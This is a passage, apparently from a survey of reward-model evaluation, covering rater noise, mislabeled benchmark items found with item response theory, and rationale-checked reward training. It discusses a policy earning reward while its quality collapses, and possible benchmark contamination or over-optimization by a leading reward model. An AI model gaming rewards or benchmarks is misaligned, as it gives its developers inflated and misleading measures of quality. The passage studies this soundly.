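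These cases show that large swings happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for their large gaps. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment. They called a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain it, so it is no surprise that they put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like in that category.

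PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, gives more evidence of how often annotators score inconsistently. For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. For one of these pairs, about overriding a reactor's safety systems, the scores were more than 30 points apart in 24.2% of cases, and one annotator gave 100 to one wording and 0 to the other. In four more pairs, one prompt was worse by the researchers' criteria, but annotators scored it as less harmful by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases. These results come from seven pairs, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse.

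Of the findings, the difference between more and less consistent annotators has the most direct consequences for training data. The researchers measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with a random selection of that annotator's scores. The half of annotators with less variation rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing the high-variation annotators from simulated panels of five changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

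However, this measure doesn't use repeat judgments. An annotator who gives 10 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a request for help with stalking will look inconsistent because they distinguished between the two. The appendix also reports that 17 prompts changed verdict when only the low-variation half voted, and 11 when only the high-variation half did. Harm labels from small panels clearly depend on who is on the panel, but that doesn't show that the removed annotators had no real preferences.

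### The random-utility objection

One objection to the argument comes from random utility theory, which treats choices as varying around an underlying value. On this view, an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can reasonably learn it. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that rate into a score gap of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences. But they reply that the theory doesn't distinguish such preferences from cases where raters have no preference, or where choices vary with something the model shouldn't learn, such as wording or the order of the answers.

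Labels from raters who have no preference are less harmful in training than in testing. These raters choose each answer about half the time, so over many labels the formula correctly gives a reward gap near zero. But a benchmark that keeps one vote per pair records an arbitrary choice as the right answer. Preferences that would change on closer reading are harmful in both training and testing. If raters chose A 75% of the time because it was longer, but would have chosen B after reading closely, the reward model learns a gap of 1.1 in A's favor.

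A related objection is that better statistics could correct for the problem, for instance by giving each annotator a separate error rate. The researchers reply that cases where an annotator has no preference need different treatment from cases where the preference depends on context, and that the errors in PluriHarms leaned toward leniency rather than canceling out. They also found inconsistency among annotators who passed attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of it. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model.

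### Repeated comparisons

PRISM and PluriHarms contain scores for single items, while reward models mostly learn from comparisons. Someone can score harshly one day and generously the next and still rank two answers in the same order. Repeated comparisons are therefore a better test of whether preferences are stable.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and made the same choice 68.0% of the time. The answers were to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted. A language model had also selected pairs with substantial differences, which should have made choosing easier.

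But every pair compared an answer that used the person's stored memories with one that did not, and people may have less stable preferences about that than about, say, accuracy. Judgments matched in 51 of 75 comparisons, which gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 79%, and the interval should be wider because each person contributed several comparisons. The scale also included "about the same", so a change from "slightly better" to a tie counted as a mismatch even though the participant had not reversed the choice. Because agreement was low, the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the participant had called one answer "much better".

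Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than quality. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how alike two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, no rating moved by more than one point. But different annotators' overall ratings correlated at only 0.467, so annotators can give stable ratings and still disagree with each other.

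Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold their choices by switching them. Fifty people compared chatbot answers and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one, and participants missed the switch in 91% of the 200 trials. This suggests that they remembered their choices poorly and perhaps had weak reasons for them. The experiment didn't measure how many would have chosen differently on a second look. The participants also agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic, only 56.1% of the time.

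### Why raters disagree with each other

Raters can disagree about a pair of answers even if each would make the same choice again. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) examined individual annotations from MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators favored different answers in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

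The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the causes, often more than one per pair. These were the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
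| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, so people could easily differ over which was better. The percentages are approximate because the researchers agreed only moderately when they coded the same examples (0.58 to 0.59 on a chance-corrected scale), but most of the causes of disagreement are differences in taste or interpretation. A majority vote on such a pair picks the more popular taste rather than correcting a mistake.

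Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained in the usual way separated the two answers in a pair about as strongly when annotators were split as when they agreed. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading model at the time, gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 84% when annotators agreed on a winner and 76% when most annotators had called the pair a tie. Training on these scores pushes a policy strongly toward one side of a question on which people differ.

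Their remedy was to predict a spread of scores for each answer, which made it easier to distinguish pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language-model judges to estimate the share of raters who would prefer answer B. In one version, the judge predicts a probability p and receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if a sampled rater chose B and 0 otherwise. The average reward is highest when p matches the true share. If 70% of raters prefer B, predicting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while predicting 1 earns 0.70. However, most of the "raters" were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different personas, so the results are weaker evidence about divisions among people.

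In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled many scores for each answer from a learned distribution. They compared these distributions with repeated human annotations and found that the scores formed more separate clusters when annotators disagreed more. Accuracy against a single vote does not measure whether a reward model captures this disagreement, because each test pair has only one winner.

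### What noisy labels do to a score

The effect of random label errors on accuracy is easy to work out. Suppose a reward model picks the truly better answer with probability a, and each label is wrong with probability e, whatever the pair and whatever the model chose. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

With e = 0.3, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 62%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 66%, so a true gain of ten points appears as four. A perfect model would score 70%. The better model still scores higher on average, but if the two models were tested on separate samples, detecting the difference with the same confidence would take more than eleven times as many pairs as with e = 0.

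Repeat judgments give a rough estimate of e, the label error rate. If errors are independent, two labels for the same pair agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². An agreement rate of 0.68 gives e = 0.2, so a perfect model would match 80% of the labels.

The 80% figure assumes the same error rate on every pair. Suppose raters always choose correctly on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. Repeat agreement is still 68%, but a perfect model would also score only 68% (36% plus half of 64%). If errors are random, 68% repeat agreement therefore implies a ceiling between 68% and 80%, before allowing for the small sample. The labels would look more reliable than they are if participants remembered their earlier choices, while ties on the rating scale would make them look less reliable.

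The same arithmetic applies to agreement between raters, which researchers sometimes mistake for the ceiling on a model's accuracy. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time on average. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound and attributes most of the remaining error of a model that scored 65.7% to ambiguous pairs. But if the experts' errors are random, 71.4% is the lowest the ceiling could be. If the experts also err at the same rate on every pair, that rate, e, is about 0.17, and a perfect model would match one expert 83% of the time and the majority of three 92% of the time. The model that scored 65.7% might therefore have a lot of room to improve.

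Systematic labeling errors are worse than random ones because they can reverse a ranking. Suppose raters choose correctly on 70 of 100 pairs and pick a longer, worse answer on the other 30. Models A and B are both right on 63 of the 70. On the other 30, A is right on 27, while B, which has the same bias toward length as the raters, is right on only 6. A is therefore right on 90 pairs and B on 69, but a benchmark that uses the raters' labels would score A at 66% and B at 87%.

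| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 69% |
| Expected score if 30% of labels are wrong at random | 66% | 58% |
| Score if raters favor length on 30 pairs | 66% | 87% |

Model B scores higher than the 70% a perfect model could reach, because it makes the same mistakes as the raters. Asking the raters again wouldn't reveal these mistakes, because they would choose the same long answers.

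The effect of label errors on training also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu reversed 30% of the training labels for two small reward models. Reversing the most clear-cut pairs left the learned signal largely intact, but reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Judging by the repeat data, raters are also least consistent on close pairs. The experiment is harsher than real labeling because it reversed all of the closest pairs, while an undecided rater would get about half of them right.

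### Reading the human-preference scores on PPE

Frick and colleagues reported accuracies from 56.6% to 68.6% on the human-preference half of PPE. These look poor beside the scores above 90 on RewardBench, but how poor they are depends on how noisy the votes are. Rearranging the formula gives a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e), which the table applies to four of the entries.

| Judge | Reported accuracy | True accuracy if e = 0.1 | If e = 0.2 | If e = 0.3 |
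|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble of language-model judges | 68.6% | 73% | 81% | 96% |
| Athene-RM-70B, the best single reward model | 66.6% | 71% | 78% | 91% |
| A rule that picks the longer answer | 59.8% | 62% | 66% | 75% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 58% | 61% | 67% |

PPE has only one vote per comparison, so there are no repeat votes from which to estimate the label error rate e, and the top judge could be anywhere from mediocre to nearly perfect. If errors were purely random, e could be at most about 0.31, because at a higher rate even a perfect judge would score below the top judge's 68.6%.

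The votes probably aren't purely random. The length rule, which picks the longer answer without considering what it says, beats Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scored 59.3%. Either length sways voters or longer answers are better more often than not, and we can't determine which from the votes alone. On the votes where the shorter answer won, Nemotron rises from near the bottom to first place with 62.7%, while Starling-RM-34B, which scored higher overall with 62.9%, falls to 39.2%. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on how often voters choose the longer answer, though this subset isn't a fairer test, since it contains only votes for the shorter one.

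Averaging many votes removes much of their random variation. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy on single votes, but its combined choices ranked PPE's 20 chatbots in an order that correlated at 0.95 with the voters' ranking. The correlation for the length rule was only 0.34. Human averages can be similarly steady. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human preference data into random halves and found a reliability of about 0.97. The paper notes that this figure is not a ceiling on human performance. A high reliability also doesn't rule out bias, because both halves would share it.

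More recent results suggest that reward models can score above the 60s. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a proprietary reward model predicted the winner of 72% to 88% of decisive human votes, depending on the domain, while a public one predicted 57% to 71%. The samples are small (120 to 376 pairs per domain) and differ from PPE's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. If errors were random, the highest score, 87.5% on maths, would require e to be at most about 0.125 on those votes. But the model could have reached that score partly by learning voters' shared habits, like Model B.

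Collecting some repeat votes would narrow the range of estimates for random noise. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. For 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Detecting biases that raters bring to both sessions would require other tests, such as rewording an item or asking raters to judge accuracy and clarity separately.

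## Wrong labels in the benchmarks and models that agree with them

Repeat judgments can't reveal labeling mistakes made by a program or a construction rule, and rechecking some 20,000 labels by hand is impractical. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels statistically, by finding items on which stronger models match the label less often than weaker models do.

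They tested 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, six of them dedicated reward models, on 20,986 items. The items come from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 (except its Ties domain), RM-Bench, JudgeBench and three factual multiple-choice tests, two on maths and one, GPQA Diamond, on graduate-level science. Land also co-authored RewardBench 2, so the audit covers some of his own work.

### The four-parameter model

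Item response theory estimates each model's ability and each item's properties from the same table of right and wrong answers. In the version that Land and Bikel used, the probability that a model of ability θ picks the labeled answer is

P(θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

This is an S-shaped curve with four parameters for each item. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends, and the discrimination, a, sets how steeply it climbs there. The floor, c, is how often a very weak model matches the label, for instance 25% by guessing among four answers. The ceiling, d, is how often an extremely strong model matches it. With c = 0.25, d = 1, a = 2 and b = 1, models of ability 0, 1 and 2 pick the labeled answer 34%, 62.5% and 91% of the time.

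The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, because the probabilities stay the same if we add the same number to every ability and difficulty, or if we stretch the scale and shrink *a* to match. Land and Bikel therefore set the average ability to about 0 and the standard deviation to about 1, so a model with ability 1 is one standard deviation above the average of the 114 models.

The method finds wrong labels using estimates of the models' abilities, which wrong labels could themselves distort. To limit this, the researchers first estimated ability from 16,300 items on which results broadly followed the models' overall ranking. They then held those estimates fixed and fitted each item separately. They excluded 137 items with a tied or invalid top answer and 1,685 on which every generative model agreed, leaving 19,164.

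### A rising curve or a falling one

The estimated ceilings were a poor guide to which labels were wrong. An item with a wrong label should have a low ceiling, because strong models should reject the labeled answer. But more than 12,000 of the estimates were practically equal to 1, so they could not be used to rank those items, and the fitting procedure sometimes converged to a bad solution. It gave one mislabeled RewardBench 2 item a ceiling of 0.73, even though models matched its label less often as their ability rose.

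Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice more, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. With d = 1, the curve can rise or stay flat but can't fall. With d = 0, the formula becomes c / (1 + exp(a(θ − b))), which can only fall or stay flat. Their indicator is the difference in fit:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the log probability the curve gives to each model's actual result, averaged over the models. If Δℓ is positive, the falling curve fits better and the item gets a flag.

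Two hypothetical items with four answers each show how this works. The table gives what share of the models in each of three equal-sized groups pick the labeled answer.

| Item | Weak models | Middling models | Strong models | Δℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with a correct label | 25% | 30% | 70% | −0.08 |
| Wrong label | 60% | 35% | 5% | +0.13 |

On the hard item, a rising curve can match all three pass rates, which gives an ℓ of −0.59. The best falling curve is a flat line at the average of 42%, which gives an ℓ of −0.68. On the mislabeled item, a falling curve fits well (−0.51), and the best rising curve is a flat line at 33% (−0.64). The two items have similar average pass rates, so accuracy alone would hardly distinguish them.

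For example, one RM-Bench prompt asks for a program in the Shakespeare Programming Language, whose code reads like a play. The answer labeled better is in Brainfuck, an unrelated language made of single-character commands, and the rejected answer uses the right language. The Δℓ for this example is 0.248.

To measure how often the flags were right, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 classify items as correctly labeled, mislabeled or subjective, meaning that both answers were acceptable. GPT-5.4 saw each item with arguments from up to three strong models for each answer. It judged 81% of the 874 flagged items mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Excluding subjective items, 95% of the top 200 had wrong labels.

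A much simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten strongest models reject the label, does nearly as well, with 91.5% in the top 200. Most of the signal therefore comes from strong models disagreeing with the label. Both methods miss many problem items. By GPT-5.4's classification, at a 3% problem rate, the roughly 18,300 unflagged items include about 550 problem items, compared with about 710 among the flagged ones, so the indicator misses around four in ten.

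### Where the errors come from

Land and Bikel read every item with a Δℓ above 0.05, except those in GPQA, and found three common sources of error. The largest is the rule used to build the benchmark. In one RM-Bench item, the user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The answer labeled better is a single sentence restating the task, and the rejected answer is a working program. The sentence is RM-Bench's shortened version of a good answer, but the shortening removed the program.

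Other benchmarks inherit errors from their sources. A JudgeBench problem asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path. The correct distance is 209.1 meters, as given in the original calculus problem. MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, introduced the error when it turned the problem into a ten-option question and marked 198.7 as correct. JudgeBench copied that key, so it labels 198.7 as right and 202.7 as wrong, although both are incorrect.

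The remaining items have no single best answer. One RewardBench prompt is a request for a slogan for an environmental charity. The answer labeled as better is "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time", and the rejected one is a more poetic line about nature's symphony. Such labels, like votes from raters with no preference, do more harm in a test than in training data.

The share of flagged items varies between benchmarks. These figures combine the counts that Land and Bikel give for each subset.

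| Benchmark | Items fitted | Flagged (Δℓ above 0) | Strongly flagged (above 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 10.1% | 4.6% |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| Three factual tests | 6,322 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

These are shares of suspicious items, not error rates, because they include subjective items and some false alarms. The flags are concentrated in a few subsets. They cover 32% of RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons and 21% of RewardBench 2's precise instruction-following items, but only 1 to 3% of RM-Bench's maths items.

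The fitted items also exclude some of the worst labels. Every generative model rejected the labeled answer on 27 items, so those items had no variation to fit. Land and Bikel inspected them by hand and judged 22 mislabeled and 5 subjective.

### When strong models agree with each other

GPT-5.4 supplied the labels for testing the method and was also one of the 114 models in the panel. Removing it from the panel barely changed the ranking of items. But the other strong models may share its biases, in which case their agreement with it would be weak evidence. The hand review, a partial check, confirmed many of the failures but also found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a label when "subjective" would have been more accurate.

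Going by the subset counts, about 60% of the items that set the ability scale are maths problems, so "strong" models here are largely those that are good at maths. If these models also tend to score detailed answers higher, the method will flag labels that favor short answers, even when readers prefer them.

In one of the 27 unanimous rejections, the prompt asks why time can seem to slow down in dangerous situations. The answer labeled as better lists six factors in one sentence. The other explains each factor but has the heading "Reduced awareness" where it should have "Heightened awareness". Land and Bikel call the label wrong because the longer answer is more useful, but a reader who cared most about accuracy, or wanted a quick reply, could reasonably agree with the label. The audit doesn't include PPE's human votes, so it doesn't measure how often strong models reject a choice that a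 real user meant.

On GPQA, which has expert labels, the method flagged 6 of 165 items, and Land and Bikel treat all six as false alarms. Weak models seem to guess on these questions, while stronger ones choose the same tempting wrong answer. Accuracy therefore falls as models get stronger, as it does on a mislabeled item, even though the label is right. A flag is thus a reason to reread an item, as Land and Bikel say, and not to reverse its label automatically.

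The single ability scale is another simplification. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues found three separate factors, including refusal strictness and truthfulness, behind 192 models' results on safety benchmarks. Ai2's BenchMIRT tool estimates several abilities at once. Some of the flags might disappear if maths and writing had separate scales.

The estimates get worse with fewer models. With 57 models instead of 114, 97% of the top 100 flags were still right, but only 85% were right with 15 models and 71% with seven. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in simulations under 18,000 conditions, reported in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* Estimation tools that can handle large benchmarks gave unreliable results for individual items when there were few models or when the models' abilities were far from a bell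 curve. The study tested four other tools, so its results are a general warning and don't apply directly to Land and Bikel's procedure.

These doubts matter most for chat items, which make up a large part of the flags. They hardly affect the plainest errors, since the Brainfuck program and the hawk's 198.7 meters are wrong by any standard.

### Reward models on preference and factual items

Land and Bikel held the item curves fixed, re-estimated each model's ability on each subset, and compared it with that model's own average. Reward models did better than their average on preference benchmarks, especially RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench's safety items, and worse on the two maths tests. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. They conclude that reward models specialize in stylistic preference over factual knowledge.

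That conclusion goes further than the results. On the factual tests, the generative models could write out their reasoning before choosing. The reward models had to score each option as if it were a chatbot's complete reply, and a bare number is unlike the full answers most of them learned to grade. A reward model could therefore do badly even if it would recognize a correct solution. The results do show that an ability estimate from preference items doesn't carry over to a different format.

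### A reward model that sides with wrong labels

Most reward models treated the flagged items much as other models did. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top scorer in the RewardBench 2 paper, was the exception. On the preference benchmarks, it agreed with detected mislabels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers.

A judge that guessed at random would match about 47% of the strongly flagged labels, since most flagged items are pairs and the rest have four options. The Skywork model's 78% is too high for weak judgment or chance to explain, so something else makes the model favor these labels. However, the 78% combines four benchmarks, and about three quarters of the strongly flagged preference items come from RM-Bench, so it may be weak evidence of how the model behaves on RewardBench 2.

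Land and Bikel suggest two explanations, accidental contamination of the training data and benchmark-specific over-optimization. In the second, developers keep choosing data and models that raise benchmark scores, so their models come to fit the benchmarks' quirks. This can happen without any test item in the training data, and it differs from over-optimizing a policy against a reward model. They say the response data aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Skywork AI hasn't released the V2 training data and doesn't appear to have replied to Land and Bikel publicly.

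A third possibility is that the model follows the same rule as the benchmark for legitimate reasons. RM-Bench's labels favor a short, correct answer over a long one with a planted error. A reward model that penalized errors and ignored length would agree with many of the labels that strong models reject. That rule would give it no reason to prefer the Brainfuck program, so measuring agreement only on clearly wrong labels would be a better test.

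### The evidence on contamination

Suspicion of the V2 models began soon after their release. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang found it hard to believe that a small scalar model could lead on every benchmark at once. In 2024, the first public dataset from the team behind the V2 models had already turned out to overlap with RewardBench. The overlap apparently came by accident through another public dataset, and the team released a cleaned version.

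Prompts in JudgeBench's knowledge section tell the model to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". The repetition has nothing to do with which answer is right, so as an indirect test, Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters and rescored five Skywork models. Four lost 4.6 to 5.9 points. The fifth, an experimental version of V2 trained on 40 million pairs, fell 13.6 points, from 80.5 to 66.9, which suggests that it had learned the template.

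But the standard V2 Llama model, the one in Land and Bikel's audit, lost only 4.6 points. Wang's result is therefore evidence against a related model trained on 14 million more pairs, and doesn't independently confirm the anomaly in the standard model. The section is so small that each of its pairs changes the score by 0.65 points.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who built the models, describe two checks for contamination. They first removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They then searched both prompts and answers for runs as short as five words and had a language model sort the matches. None of the new matches turned out to be real contamination. These checks would catch copied text but could miss a paraphrase, and Wang notes that a multiple-choice question with its options reordered can also go undetected.

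RewardBench 2 is harder to copy by accident because most of its prompts were unpublished. It also came out after Liu, Zeng and colleagues had run their main experiments on data quality. The other benchmarks' prompts and answers were nearly all public by October 2024.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a route to over-optimization. They used the average score on six public benchmarks to compare ways of filtering data, and they advise other developers to stop adding data when gains in that average become small. Choosing data this way, even honestly, favors data that suits the benchmarks' labels. Data can also suit one benchmark because of where it came from. In their comparison of public datasets, a reward model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes scored highest, at 69.4%, on PPE's human votes, which come from the same website, but it scored only 52.2 on RewardBench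 2.

The training pairs can't fully explain the scores, though. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.8 on RM-Bench, while models built on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B scored 86.1 and 82.6. All three would have trained on any test items that leaked into those pairs. Llama may have started with more useful knowledge, or, as Wang suspects, its earlier training may have included some of the test material.

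The best evidence for the model comes from a private test set. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that the model agreed with human judgments on 81.2% of it, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. Leaked test items couldn't have raised that score. But the company created both the test and the training data, so both may reflect conventions that other people wouldn't share.

### How many points are at stake

The direct gain from agreeing with wrong labels is easy to estimate. If a share q of the labels is wrong, a model that matches 78% of them gains

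q × (0.78 − 0.38)

over a peer that matches 38% and is otherwise equal. At q = 4%, that is 1.6 points. This is a reasonable figure for RewardBench 2, where strongly flagged items make up 4.1% of the total once each domain has its proper weight and Ties counts as error-free. It assumes that the 78% and 38% hold for RewardBench 2 on its own.

The Skywork model scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2. The next entry in Malik and colleagues' table, a generative judge, scored 82.1, and wrong labels could account for most of that 2.0-point lead. They would account for about a fifth of the Skywork model's 7.6-point lead over INF-ORM, the best older scalar model in the earlier comparison, and less than a tenth of its 17.4-point lead over INF-ORM on RM-Bench.

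If 4% of RM-Bench's labels are wrong, a judge that always picked the better answer would score 96%. The experimental Skywork model scores 96.0%. Either it almost always picks the better answer, or it matches some wrong labels and makes real mistakes on correctly labeled pairs, or many of the flagged labels are defensible.

If the cause is contamination, 1.6 points understates its effect on the score, because a model that had memorized labels would also get credit for correctly labeled items it couldn't have judged on its own. Suppose the model had memorized a share m of all labels and, on the rest, agreed with wrong labels as often as its peers did (38%). Its 78% agreement with wrong labels would then mean m + (1 − m) × 0.38 = 0.78, so m would be about 65%.

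That would mean a score without memorization of about 80 on RM-Bench, not far from the Qwen version's 82.6. On RewardBench 2, it would mean about 55, below the 61.3 of the smallest model in the series, which has 0.6 billion parameters. That much memorization is conceivable for RM-Bench but very unlikely for RewardBench 2. Land and Bikel have published the items they detected, so developers can drop them and score their models again. That would remove the direct gain, but any credit for memorized correct labels would remain until someone tested the models on new items.

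## Correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons

A reward model can agree with a sound label for a reason unrelated to what the person wanted, and a benchmark will still count its verdict as correct. Testing Premise 2, that models agree with the labels by detecting what people want, therefore requires some evidence of how they reach their verdicts. For generative reward models, one kind of evidence is the rationale they write before giving a verdict. For scalar models, researchers have to infer the reasons from patterns in which pairs the models get right.

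### Scoring the rationale

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user froze during a presentation and feels terrible about it. Answer A sympathizes and gives three tips in a bulleted list. Answer B explains that the fear involves the amygdala and tells the user to practice more. The reward model correctly prefers A, but its rationale is that a bulleted list is easier to scan than a dense paragraph. The reference rationale is that A acknowledges the user's feelings while B is clinical and insensitive. A policy trained on verdicts like this one could earn reward by putting insensitive advice into bullet points.

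Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness. To measure it, they added reference rationales to RewardBench 2, the human-preference half of PPE, and HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators explain their choices. They split each RewardBench 2 item into three pairs and left out the Ties domain, so their scores tend to be higher than the official ones.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and then checked each reward model's rationale in three stages:

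1. It picks out the decisive factors in the reference, such as a factual error or a missed instruction, and ignores generic comments.
2. It looks for those factors in the reward model's rationale. A vague remark that one answer is "more detailed" doesn't count, and neither does a complaint about tone when the reference points to a calculation error.
3. It decides whether the rationale is consistent with the reference, yes or no.

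This gives three measures for a set of N pairs:

label accuracy = right verdicts / N

spurious correctness = right verdicts with a failed rationale / right verdicts

fidelity score = right verdicts with a passed rationale / N

The fidelity score is therefore accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). If a model judges 80 of 100 pairs correctly but its rationales for 20 of those 80 fail, its accuracy is 80%, its spurious correctness is 25% and its fidelity score is 60%.

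### Equal accuracy, unequal policies

The main evidence that wrong reasons matter even when the verdict is correct is a comparison between RRM-32B, a specialized generative reward model, and Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model used as a judge. Their accuracy is almost identical.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B |
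|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2 (pairs) | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| PPE human preferences | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

Lai and colleagues then used each reward model to train the same starting policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO. For every prompt, the reward model compared the policy's answer with one written in advance by another language model. The policy received +1 if its answer won and wasn't too long, and −1 otherwise. Short answers could be up to 60% longer than the other model's answer, and long ones up to 40% longer.

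Reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The length limit means the RRM-32B policy can't have earned its reward just by writing ever longer answers.

Lai and colleagues plot this collapse but leave the policy trained with RRM-32B out of their results table. Its average score, calculated from the correlations they report, is about 54.8. Training with RRM-32B therefore raised the starting policy's score of 53.9 by only about 0.9 points, while training with Qwen3-14B raised it to 59.1.

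One pair of reward models is weak evidence, so Lai and colleagues also correlated each measure with the average score of the resulting policy. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.366 for accuracy and 0.947 for the fidelity score. But these figures come from only seven reward models (RRM-32B and six versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B), so the 95% interval for the accuracy correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.9.

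RRM-32B also accounts for much of the contrast. The last two columns below show the correlations without it, recalculated from the published scores of the other six models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 (pairs) | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
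| PPE human preferences | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity is still the better predictor on all three benchmarks, but accuracy no longer looks like a poor one. Six related models are too few to establish that one measure is better than the other. The comparison does show that two reward models with the same accuracy can produce very different policies.

### Training on rationales

Bad rationales and bad policies might both come from a generally weaker reward model, so a correlation between them can't show that one leads to the other. Lai and colleagues therefore trained two versions of new reward models from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They rewarded one version for every correct verdict and the other, which they call R-Align, only when the rationale also matched the reference. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, checked the rationales during this training because Gemini would have cost too much.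 They then used each reward model to train a Qwen3-8B policy.

| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 pairs | Spurious correctness on the same pairs | Average score of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 82.7 | 24.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts only | 89.2 | 25.9 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 89.8 | 21.7 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 87.9 | 20.1 | 59.1 |
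| 14B, trained on verdicts only | 88.1 | 29.0 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 92.0 | 14.6 | 61.7 |

Training the 8B model on verdicts alone raised its benchmark accuracy by 6.5 points, but the policy it produced was slightly worse than before.

The fairest test of rationale training is also at 8B, where the two trained versions differ by less than a point in accuracy on all three benchmarks. The R-Align policy scored 2.1 points higher on average. It did better on coding and on two tests of general conversation, but worse on an instruction-following test (26.9 against 30.3) and a multi-turn conversation test (51.7 against 55.0). The paper reports only one result per policy and doesn't show how much scores vary across repeated runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

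The 14B results are harder to interpret. R-Align improved both accuracy and rationales, so either could explain the better policy. Training on verdicts alone raised spurious correctness by almost nine points without making the policy worse, which doesn't fit the idea that worse rationales lead to worse policies. The R-Align models also had more training information than the models they were compared with, because they learned from Gemini's reasons as well as from the labels. Part of their advantage may come from having a stronger teacher.

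### Whose reasons count as right

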